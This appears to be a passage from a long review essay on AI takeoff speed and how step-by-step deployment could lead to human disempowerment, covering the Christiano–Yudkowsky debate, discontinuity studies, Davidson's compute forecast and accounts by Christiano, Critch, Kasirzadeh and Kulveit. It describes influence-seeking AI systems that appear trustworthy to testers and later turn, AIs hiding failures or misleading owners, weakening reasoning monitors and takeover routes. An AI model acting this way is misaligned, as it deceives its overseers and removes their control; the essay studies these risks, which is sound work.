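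Yudkowsky also thought that institutions would keep weaker AI from having much economic effect. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. An AI that designed one in an hour would hardly change anything unless it could also ignore regulators, which would remove the delay entirely. He expected world output to grow at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

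He doubted that passing Christiano's test would help anyone survive. In one of his examples, language models persuade voters in a few developed countries to open their borders and allow more housing, and world output doubles in four years. Then someone builds a much more general AI and everybody dies anyway.

Christiano responded that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. From then on, research would speed up much as in Solomonoff's model, with the first doubling taking perhaps a year and each later one taking half as long as the one before. If AI first overtook people when it was already doubling its abilities every ten seconds, there would have to be some reason it had contributed so little until then. The one possible reason he accepted was that people had refused to use AI in AI research. If they then changed their minds one day, a hard takeoff would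 be very likely.

He also thought it was easier to make a surprising advance in a neglected field than in one where many companies were already spending all they could. He expected cumulative investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars by the time AI became decisive, leaving few easy improvements for a single team to find that others had missed. This is a reason to expect a smaller lead for the front-runner as well as continuous progress, but only if competitors actually spend that much.

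Yudkowsky's counterexamples show that smooth technical progress does not guarantee smooth effects, though not how often the effects are abrupt. He used them to point out flaws in Christiano's reasoning and did not insist on any one scenario. The point about regulation is especially damaging to a test based on world output, because a country could have extremely capable AI for years and still forbid most profitable uses of it.

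### How often technologies jump

Another critic of the gradual view complained that somebody can always find a measure on which a surprising advance looks like a straight line. The largest study of the question has the opposite problem, because its measures were chosen for seeming to show sudden jumps.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which AI Impacts kept extending until 2020, measured jumps in other technologies to provide a starting point for forecasts about AI. The study grew out of a concern about who would end up with power. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) asked whether AI would let a small group take over the world, and thought this was possible without a jump in AI progress but less likely.

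For each technology, the researchers picked a measure, estimated its earlier rate of progress and calculated how many years early each advance came. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. A rise of 200 units would normally have taken 100 years, so the invention came 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it amounted to at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure to be obvious.

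They examined 38 trends and found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of them (32%). All of these jumps came from ten events, including the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge and the Paris Gun, a German First World War artillery piece that fired shells about 25 miles into the air. The most extreme modern case was the atomic bomb. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

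The two trends from AI showed no such jump. Ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 never moved more than ten years ahead of their trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, was also no more than ten years ahead of its trend, though the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

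The 32% figure is a poor guide to technology in general. According to a discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, it covers only cases where someone suspected a jump and a quick check then made one look likely. AI Impacts regards the figure as a loose upper limit. Even in this sample, large and robust jumps occurred in only about 0.1% of trends per year, which implies roughly a 3% chance per trend over thirty years.

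In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) nevertheless found that jumps were more common than expected. Trends in secondary features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. That fits Christiano's view in the 2021 debate that progress is smoother on the things people mainly want.

Other cases support Yudkowsky's point about thresholds. Aeroplanes steadily gained speed and range after 1903, but they could not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they managed it in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best ships, so the record jumped after eighty years of slow gains.

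Jumps also tended to be followed by faster growth. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further rapid progress, so evidence about continuity would also be evidence about speed. The study contains no direct evidence about how large a lead one AI company could gain.

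### A bet on school mathematics

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for predictions that would separate their views and found it surprisingly hard. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a difficult contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano later clarified on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he meant an AI built before the contest.

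A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, because he had given it twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit, because his probability for that outcome (92%) was not very different from Yudkowsky's (84%).

Christiano also wrote that if he lost, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But he warned that the result would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extend.

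Christiano lost in July 2025, when experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. He confirmed the result, which by his own rule was evidence for a harder takeoff, even though many people in the field had been moving towards expecting a softer one.

How sudden the result was depends on which earlier AI it is compared with. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written before the 2025 contest, notes that Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system, had solved four of the six problems in 2024. The AI systems that won gold in 2025 solved five. The improvement was larger compared with general-purpose language models, which had solved only two of six problems on a similar American contest earlier that year. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little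 about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was far harder.

The bet was therefore mostly a test of how soon AI would become good at mathematics. It also offers evidence about whether one company had a large lead. Two companies solved the same five problems at the same contest, so neither seems to have been far ahead of the other in this kind of mathematics.

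### Davidson's three-year takeoff

Forecasts can also start from the inputs to AI. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson forecast that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it.

Davidson measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power:

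effective compute = algorithm quality × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

An algorithm that needs half as much computing power for the same result doubles effective compute. Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The length of takeoff is roughly this gap divided by the speed at which effective compute grows.

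Human investment alone would multiply effective compute by about three each year, which crosses the gap in eight years. A more careful treatment of the obstacles to investment lengthens this to twelve. When Davidson lets AI do a growing share of the research on algorithms and chips, takeoff shortens to five years. He then ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which gave the following spread:

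| Share of runs with a shorter takeoff | Years, for tasks in the whole economy | Years, for tasks in AI and chip research |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 |

Takeoff looks longer in AI research because it may start earlier there. If AI research is easier to automate than other work, AI will already be doing much of that research by the time it can do 20% of other tasks.

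Davidson's model cannot show that progress will be continuous, because it assumes that capabilities improve smoothly with effective compute. It also leaves out delays between building an AI and using it, and assumes that data is never scarce. Davidson adjusted his own forecast for such limits and kept the median at three years, but put a 10% probability on a takeoff of less than about four months. The model's important result is that takeoff may be very fast even if each system is preceded by a slightly worse one.

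Faster growth increases the leader's advantage. If effective compute grows 10,000-fold in three years, a project six months ahead has about 4.6 times as much as its rival. If the same growth takes 0.8 years, it has more than 300 times as much. These figures assume that both projects follow the same path, and effective compute is very different from military power. But they show why a continuous takeoff could still leave one project far ahead.

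### What staged releases changed

*Foom & Doom 1* notes that in the older stories of a small team and a sudden takeoff, the AI needed very little computing power. Large language models later developed differently. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that OpenAI became convinced around 2017 that computing power drove progress, after several projects improved consistently as the company scaled them up.

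This made step 2 of Christiano's argument easier to believe. A developer whose next system needs many times more chips will normally have built a smaller one already. Companies also began to sell these smaller systems while stronger ones were still in development. Outside researchers could then study the released systems' mistakes, and governments could see how they affected schools and offices.

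In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it used to regard AGI as a single discontinuous moment. On that view, developers could only practice for AGI by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in 2019, it at first withheld the full version for fear of malicious use. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it releases each system to learn how to make the next one safe, a policy called iterative deployment.

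OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described an iterative, empirical approach in which researchers try to align very capable systems and learn from what works. OpenAI remarks that people judged the release of ChatGPT later that year largely by what they already expected. Those who expected continuous progress saw the release as a chance to learn, while those who expected a jump saw it as harmful to safety.

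The same thing happened with Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, when Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed it in 2021. Yudkowsky saw a surprisingly capable tool that had appeared suddenly, while Christiano saw an early version that was still almost useless and would improve steadily with each doubling of scale. Both descriptions were reasonable, which limits how much anyone can infer from a series of public releases.

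A company can also release its systems gradually even if its internal progress is uneven, because it chooses when to publish a model and may keep a stronger one for itself. OpenAI has a commercial reason to favour a theory in which selling a product helps safety. None of this makes the theory wrong, but outside evidence deserves more weight than the company's preference for it.

*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* makes a different criticism, that people who wait for visible effects before responding to exponential growth will always respond too late. If a problem doubles every month and society needs three months to react, the problem will be eight times as large by the time anyone acts. For iterative deployment to work, progress therefore has to be continuous and also slow enough for people to learn between releases.

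*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making AGI safe, assumes that general capabilities will not jump relative to the computing power, research effort and data that go into them. DeepMind calls this "approximate continuity". It does not assume that progress will also be gradual over calendar time, because AI might speed up the research itself.

Under this assumption, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of AI and correct mistaken beliefs as they go, so the methods do not have to work on arbitrarily capable systems from the start. But capabilities could still advance very quickly without violating the assumption. If automated researchers did ten years of work in one year, developers who tested their systems every six months would face five years' worth of change between tests. DeepMind accepts that foresight is still necessary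 and that less predictable improvement calls for wider safety margins.

### Speed, jumps and leads in late 2026

Recent models of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, focus on software because better algorithms do not have to wait for new chip factories. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* describes a scenario in which three to five years of progress happen in less than one. Davidson's forecast of superintelligence within a year of full automation relies on similar feedback, since he expected AGI to multiply the effort going into software more than tenfold.

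How much a company extends its lead by automating AI research depends on when its rivals do the same. Suppose a company six months ahead of its rival automates its research and makes four years of ordinary progress in one. If the rival reaches the same stage six months later and speeds up equally, it ends the year two years of ordinary progress behind. If the rival never automates, it ends three and a half years behind. Neither case requires a discontinuity, but both assume that the leader's ideas don't leak.

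OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that internal results suggested the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Pachocki expected further capability jumps at least as large as recent ones within a few years, and called for developers to slow down where necessary. OpenAI's *Hello World* had earlier raised the question of whether the whole field should slow as it approached such systems. Pachocki's statement is evidence about speed from someone with access to unpublished results, but others cannot check those results. A jump between two generations of models may also fit DeepMind's idea of continuity if the later one used far more computing power.

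Pachocki also describes progress as uneven. Current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure, and a developer's priorities also affect which skills improve. OpenAI, for example, believes it could make its models better at mathematics research, but considers automated AI research more urgent. A smooth overall trend could therefore hide large jumps in particular skills.

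Pachocki also observes in the essay that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computing power, which would help the largest companies stay ahead. But OpenAI pursues automated research because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier, which suggests it expects competitors to automate their research too.

Safety work could slow takeoff. Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on how well developers can monitor their models, and reports that one of OpenAI's main monitoring methods, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. If companies wait until they trust their monitoring, takeoff could last longer than the technology alone would require.

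In computer security, Pachocki writes, models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of systems. A danger like this can appear suddenly even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps in a row, and any failure ends it. If each step is 80% reliable, the whole attack succeeds about 0.1% of the time. That rises to 74% if each step is 99% reliable, and to 97% at 99.9%. This is only a rough illustration, because real agents can retry a failed step. The first flight across the Atlantic was similar, in that steady gains didn't change the record until they were enough for the whole journey.

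A model's hacking skill can improve smoothly and still suddenly expose a company's network to attack, and the smoothness makes little difference to that company. Such a change would fit both DeepMind's kind of continuity and Yudkowsky's warning about sudden effects. It would be weak evidence of how far ahead the leader is, because that depends on how soon a competitor's model can do the same.

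## How failure could come about through step-by-step deployment

In a continuous takeoff there is a period, perhaps only a few years long, when AI systems are capable enough to run companies and government offices but none can overpower the others. In the early stories about a single AI, this period lasts a weekend. In a continuous takeoff, people give AI systems most of the power they have during this period, such as a budget or authority over staff. People can also compare systems, notice mistakes and take back a job they gave to an AI, which is one reason a continuous takeoff sounds safer. Anyone who still expects a catastrophe has to explain why people would keep handing over more power and what would stop them from taking it back.

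Four accounts from 2019 to 2025 try to explain how step-by-step deployment of AI could lead to failure. They disagree about whether the AI systems need to have bad goals and about what the final outcome would be.

### Easy targets, then a sudden breakdown

A year after arguing for continuous takeoff, Christiano (2019) described in *What failure looks like* how AI might go wrong in such a world. Companies and governments already use machine learning widely, but nobody has learned how to make AI reliably try to do what people intend, and this leads to two problems.

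One problem is that AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, because trial and error works well for them, but helps less with other goals. A campaign can test thousands of messages to find out which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe might eventually do so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Investors might own increasingly profitable companies while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves.

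For a while people fix these problems by choosing better measures and banning the worst tricks. As the systems become more complicated, the fixes also require AI, which again pursues something measurable. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Many people do get richer, so informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone recognises the failure, as human reasoning has less and less effect on where society goes.

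Training may also produce systems that want influence. It tries out many patterns of behaviour and keeps the ones that score well. A system that wants influence for its own sake will also score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. If testers reward systems for seeming trustworthy, such a system has a reason to seem trustworthy. Christiano did not know how often training would produce these systems. Training might fix a system's goals while the system is still too simple to seek influence by performing well, but he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

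These systems do useful work at first, though a few fail visibly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. The point of no return comes when society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from controlling what is left after a collapse than from continuing to behave well. A war or a serious cyberattack might start the collapse, with a few systems failing and the disruption pushing others into conditions their training did not prepare them for. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and nothing happens, and their emergency response runs into the same problem.

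One reviewer of the essay described this breakdown as the "treacherous turn" happening piecemeal across society. Christiano expects some early warnings, as Adamczewski did if progress was gradual. But if people deal promptly with every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one, and without seeing one they may not accept expensive precautions. This is plausible if the repairs hide the cause of the failures without removing it.

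Christiano's account assumes fairly broad deployment, which is less likely if takeoff is faster. He wrote that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the familiar story of one AI taking over, with the same basic problems arising inside a single laboratory. Faster progress would make these problems worse, but he would still worry about them even with several years of warning.

### The production web

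In Christiano's scenario, the AI systems have the wrong goals. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, attributes failure mostly to competition. His scenario starts with several technology companies selling "management assistants" based on the same published algorithm. Managers discover the software can run their teams almost unaided, and companies that automate less begin to lose business.

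The most automated companies in construction, materials and utilities make deals faster with one another than with anyone else. They form a "production web", a group of companies that can supply all of one another's needs. Within a few years they replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Their products are so cheap that a competition case against them would fail, because courts ask whether consumers are worse off.

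By the time people agree that these companies no longer serve them, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so it is too late to reverse course. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom until the stricter ones give in. The ending stays the same, which is why Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process". Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone can lead, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little if competition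 pushed another company into the same role. Critch wants researchers to work on reducing competitive pressure as well as on the goals of individual systems.

The production web requires several independent actors, but it doesn't require a slow takeoff. The fastest version goes from new bargaining software to factories that build more factories across the Earth's surface in a little over a year.

Critch considered this kind of failure much more likely than a takeover by one system. In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that humanity would die out this century because competing cultures relaxed control of their technology, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2024 Critch saw a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result.

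### Damage that adds up

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, harms from ordinary AI systems make one another worse. For example, people who no longer trust the news are harder to organise in an emergency, and governments that fear unrest increase surveillance, which further reduces trust.

Kasirzadeh's story set in 2040 reaches its crisis when AI-driven cyberattacks shut down power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable financial markets crash. Years of fabricated media have left people unwilling to believe official instructions, so riots spread and governments fail to work together. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars. The point of no return comes earlier, when society has become too fragile to recover from a shock, but Kasirzadeh does not say how anyone would recognise it.

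Kasirzadeh argues that damage spreads differently in decisive and accumulative catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligence's influence reaches almost every part of society, and each gain in power helps it get more. Accumulative damage starts locally, spreads through particular connections and gradually weakens society's ability to repair itself. Kasirzadeh's scenario blurs this contrast somewhat, because it includes a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society.

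The account doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff, unless a superintelligence arrives before the damage has built up.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues explain gradual loss of control in the most detail. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly without failing. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

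Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Companies make what people want largely because people have money, and people have money mainly because their work is useful. If AI does the work more cheaply, both links weaken. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to acquire, which makes replacement more likely. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first as automation proceeds, then collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

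Culture has also depended on people. Harmful ideologies have often spread, but one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens if AIs can create ideas, pass them on and act on them. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Conversations that people posted online became training data, and models from other companies can now imitate the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a pattern can persist partly because AI reproduces it easily.

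States need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that depend on oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens, and a state that depended on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. Even a dictator currently needs police officers who will follow orders. Automated police would remove that need and could also stop protests before they grew.

A possible remedy is to use one part of society to correct another, for instance by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Redistribution solves the economic problem only if political institutions keep working well, but AI weakens those too.

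Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible endings. In "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable but have a shrinking say in what happens. In "absolute disempowerment", AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a study of risk pathways, follows the second. Kulveit and colleagues don't specify a point of no return, and they list the search for tipping points as a research priority. They assume no sudden jump in capability and no AI that deliberately seeks power, but their scenario requires takeoff to be slow enough for institutions to reorganise around AI.

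### A firm, its competitor and its regulator

Suppose two wholesalers, Alder and Birch, supply most of a country's supermarkets. Both use AI to choose suppliers, and at both companies human staff review each decision. The review takes a day, and by then the best deals have gone. The companies' yearly profits, in millions, depend on whether they keep it:

| | Birch keeps review | Birch drops review |
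|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps review** | Alder 10, Birch 10 | Alder 4, Birch 14 |
| **Alder drops review** | Alder 14, Birch 4 | Alder 8, Birch 8 |

Alder earns more by dropping the review, whatever Birch does. If Birch keeps the review, Alder earns 14 million instead of 10 million, and if Birch drops it, Alder earns 8 million instead of 4 million. Birch is in the same position, so each company's AI can honestly advise dropping the review. Both companies drop it and earn 8 million each, although both would have preferred to keep it and earn 10 million each.

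The regulator has 20 inspectors, who can each read 100 contracts a year. That was enough when the wholesalers signed 2,000 a year, but their AIs now sign 50,000, so the inspectors can read only 4% of them. The regulator buys an AI that reads every contract and flags any that might raise prices or cause shortages. For several years food gets cheaper and shortages become rarer. Nobody checks whether the wholesalers could still operate without AI.

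After ten years, the reviewers have retired and nobody has trained replacements. AI-run chemical companies have begun to outbid food producers for farmland. Food prices rise, and voters want people back in charge of the food supply. Training enough staff would take three years, during which food would cost even more.

At this stage the country depends on AI but has not permanently lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes such dependence from permanent disempowerment, which requires people to lose their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Here they could still get it back by putting up with three expensive years. The loss becomes permanent only if something keeps blocking the attempt. The companies might lobby against it, or officials might no longer understand the rules well enough to rewrite them. The move from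 dependence to permanent loss is the least certain step in the example, as in the accounts above.

If Alder's AI instead improved itself over a weekend in the first year and took control of both companies and the government, the sequence would stop after Alder's decision to delegate. That decision might have given the AI the chance to take over, but the later steps require a competitor that is still in business and officials who still make decisions. Birch would not drop its review to keep up with Alder, because Birch's decisions would no longer matter, and the regulator would never have to cope with 50,000 contracts. The outcome would depend on one AI's goals, as it did in the early lists.

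### Would an aligned AI warn people?

In a long exchange with Critch about the production web, Christiano objected that the wholesalers' AIs should be able to see the danger coming. He asked why a company's AI chief executive, if aligned with the shareholders, wouldn't explain the situation to the board and help look for a way out. In his view, an AI that keeps a board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board wants is clearly misaligned. If he is right, the production web is an ordinary alignment failure that happens in many companies at once.

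Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. If each of a million decisions preserves 99.99% of the match between what the AI does and what people want, and the losses multiply, the remaining match is 0.9999^1,000,000, or less than 10^−43. This calculation assumes that errors never cancel out and that nobody corrects them. It therefore proves little about real companies, but it shows why "almost aligned" may not be good enough.

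Critch's practical answer was better. In it, a company's board and its AI meet regularly to check that the AI is doing what the board wants, but the meetings slow the company down. In this version, the AI warns the board that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well without the meetings. The board cancels them anyway because its competitors have cancelled theirs. Every board wishes the others would stop cancelling meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement.

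The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that bargaining would fail so badly. He pointed out in 2021 that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's roughly $130 trillion in output, and China more than $14 trillion. A handful of governments could therefore force companies to slow down, and they regularly regulate companies over much smaller dangers. Shulman expected these governments to act if their own AI advisers honestly told them that they were about to die along with everyone else, much as they have avoided nuclear war. He acknowledged that this might change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers.

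Critch thought each dangerous change might be too small to prompt such a meeting. For example, a group within one country could start to value efficiency over human interests, its companies could grow a little faster, and other countries could copy them to keep up. Shulman's argument is convincing against a story in which people run out of oxygen while their aligned advisers look on, but it is weaker against a slow loss of influence. A warning that citizens will have less say in thirty years resembles a warning about climate change more than one about nuclear war, and governments have responded to climate change slowly.

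Asking several AIs may not help either. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* observes that when AI agents are too alike, an unusual situation can make them all fail together, which looks from outside like genuine agreement. So when five AI advisers give a minister the same reassuring answer, it may be no more reliable than an answer from one.

The objection doesn't affect all four accounts equally. Christiano's influence-seeking systems have no reason to warn anyone. The systems in Kasirzadeh's story may be too limited to foresee the collapse. The objection is stronger against Kulveit and colleagues, since they say that disempowerment could happen even if every AI does what it is asked. They suggest building AI delegates to represent ordinary people's interests, but don't think aligning each system with its owner is enough. An AI company's owners may want less regulation, for example,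 and an aligned AI would help them get it.

### Would owners and voters take back control?

Christiano also argued that owners could afford to keep looking after people. Suppose the average investor reinvests 99% of their income, while one investor reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. If the growth rate of each investor's wealth is proportional to the share of income they reinvest, the second investor's share of the economy falls by only about a third while the economy grows 10,000-fold, since 10,000^(−0.04) ≈ 0.69. Christiano's rough estimate was a fall of about half, which is still slow. Critch expected systems that ignored human values to have a larger advantage early on, but did not estimate its size.

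The calculation assumes that people keep what they own. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Most people also own little capital, so they would have to rely on votes, strikes or protest.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual accounts seriously underestimate this kind of resistance. Jedlička objects that all the feedback in Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues makes matters worse, as if society would watch its own decline without responding. The paper cites the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, writers have gone on strike for limits on AI, campaigners have gone on hunger strike, and others have tried to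 sabotage training data. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has stricter rules on AI and more protection for workers than the United States, and China's government controls both companies and public debate more tightly. The same technology might therefore produce unemployment in one place, a ban in another and a civil conflict in a third. Such a conflict might set "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or companions depend on AI, against people who have lost their jobs to it. Emotional attachment could strengthen the loyalists' side. Jedlička cites a 2026 study in which, within days, children formed strong bonds with robots that could not speak.

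The paper's main new idea is a "social singularity", in which people's expectations of superintelligence abruptly change society before any superintelligence exists. If enough people believe such a system is coming, they may stop or redirect its development, which would keep the prediction from coming true.

This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating damage includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution and explain why automated police might prevent it. Outside the two papers that Jedlička examines, Christiano expects populist movements to arise and states to try to slow down. In one of Critch's versions, people demand a shutdown that governments can't carry out without a civil war. The Luddites are also an awkward example, since Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

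But none of the four accounts works out when resistance would succeed, which probably matters, as Jedlička argues. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so workers have the most power before AI can replace them, which may also be when wages are rising and few people see a reason to strike. An early political crisis could therefore prevent gradual disempowerment, while the same crisis ten years later might not. Jedlička still accepts that people could gradually and permanently lose control even while living peacefully with AI.

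### What anyone can measure so far

Empirical evidence is still thin. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in individual situations where people use language models. Following an AI's advice is not disempowering in itself, but it becomes so if, for example, it gives the person a distorted picture of reality or leads to value judgments that aren't really their own. The paper also suggests an earlier step in the gradual route, in which people will probably compete with other people who work with AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents.

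A study of this kind can show that some users let AI replace their own judgment, but not whether companies or governments have stopped needing those users. To measure that, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of new laws. A fall in labour's share of output far below its usual 60% would be an especially clear sign. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control may go unnoticed until people have given up their authority. It finds that even within the armed forces, researchers still lack a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

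### Is the result existential?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more connected. COVID-19 showed this when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This connection explains why a collapse might spread to every country, but not why the survivors couldn't rebuild over the following centuries, and the world did recover from the pandemic. Kasirzadeh's account therefore explains a global catastrophe better than a permanent one.

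Disempowerment, by contrast, could well be permanent, because the AI systems would still be there, but it might not be very bad for the people living through it. Kulveit and colleagues count even a comfortable version as an enormous loss, since humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own goals. People who care mainly about living standards may disagree. The absolute version, in which people can't afford food or energy, is much easier to call existential, but more would have to go wrong for it to happen.

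Christiano's view fell somewhere in between. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. If people were certain to fail as badly as possible, he thought the loss would be close to 100%. These figures cover both sudden and gradual failures. In his 2019 account of the slow drift, people still spread to other stars, but their present values are only one of many influences on what happens there, and not an especially strong one.

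## How risk frameworks of the 2020s rearranged the routes

Yampolskiy's 2015 matrix had no obvious place for a case like the two wholesalers, in which neither company's AI is defective. Most well-known frameworks since 2019 have room for such cases but develop them unevenly, and few mention takeoff when explaining their categories.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, people working on AI policy commonly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, somebody uses AI unethically, for example to fake a politician's speech. In an accident, an AI system does something its makers didn't intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this scheme leaves out structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

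Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Armies relied on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilise and couldn't mobilise only in part. On one prominent reading, this pressure helped start and widen the war, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. AI could create similar pressure if it helped one nuclear power find another's missile submarines. The threatened country might then feel forced to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI took part in the fighting.

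Structure can also explain what looks like an ordinary accident. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018 after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. The car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash, though commentators first blamed its vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

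Zwetsloot and Dafoe look for structural risks, which would stay about the same even if one person or company behaved differently. Critch's production web fits this description. But a structural risk can also be sudden, like a nuclear crisis that is over in an hour. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention monopolies, job losses and the erosion of privacy, which are slower, but they don't explain how any of these could lead to a permanent loss of human control.

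Dafoe made that connection in 2020, in an account of AI governance that described three perspectives on advanced AI:

- **Superintelligence:** one AI agent, or a few, becomes vastly more capable than people.
- **Ecology:** many AI systems, some of them more like services or companies than agents, together outperform people at important tasks.
- **General-purpose technology:** AI resembles steam power or electricity, and changes economies, armies and governments even if no single system is especially powerful.

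Dafoe thought the ecology and general-purpose perspectives revealed their own routes to existential catastrophe. One is permanent totalitarian rule. Another is "value erosion", in which competition leads people to sacrifice whatever doesn't help them win. Dafoe credits Bostrom with discussing value erosion 16 years earlier, in a 2004 paper on evolution.

One reader objected that competition often makes products safer, because customers pay extra for safe cars and baby products. The reader thought competition reduces safety mainly when the harm falls on outsiders. Dafoe replied that competitors neglect whatever part of safety doesn't help them win, and that people in a close contest may accept dangers even to themselves. The disagreement matters less for catastrophic risks, because most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outsiders.

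### Many people and many systems

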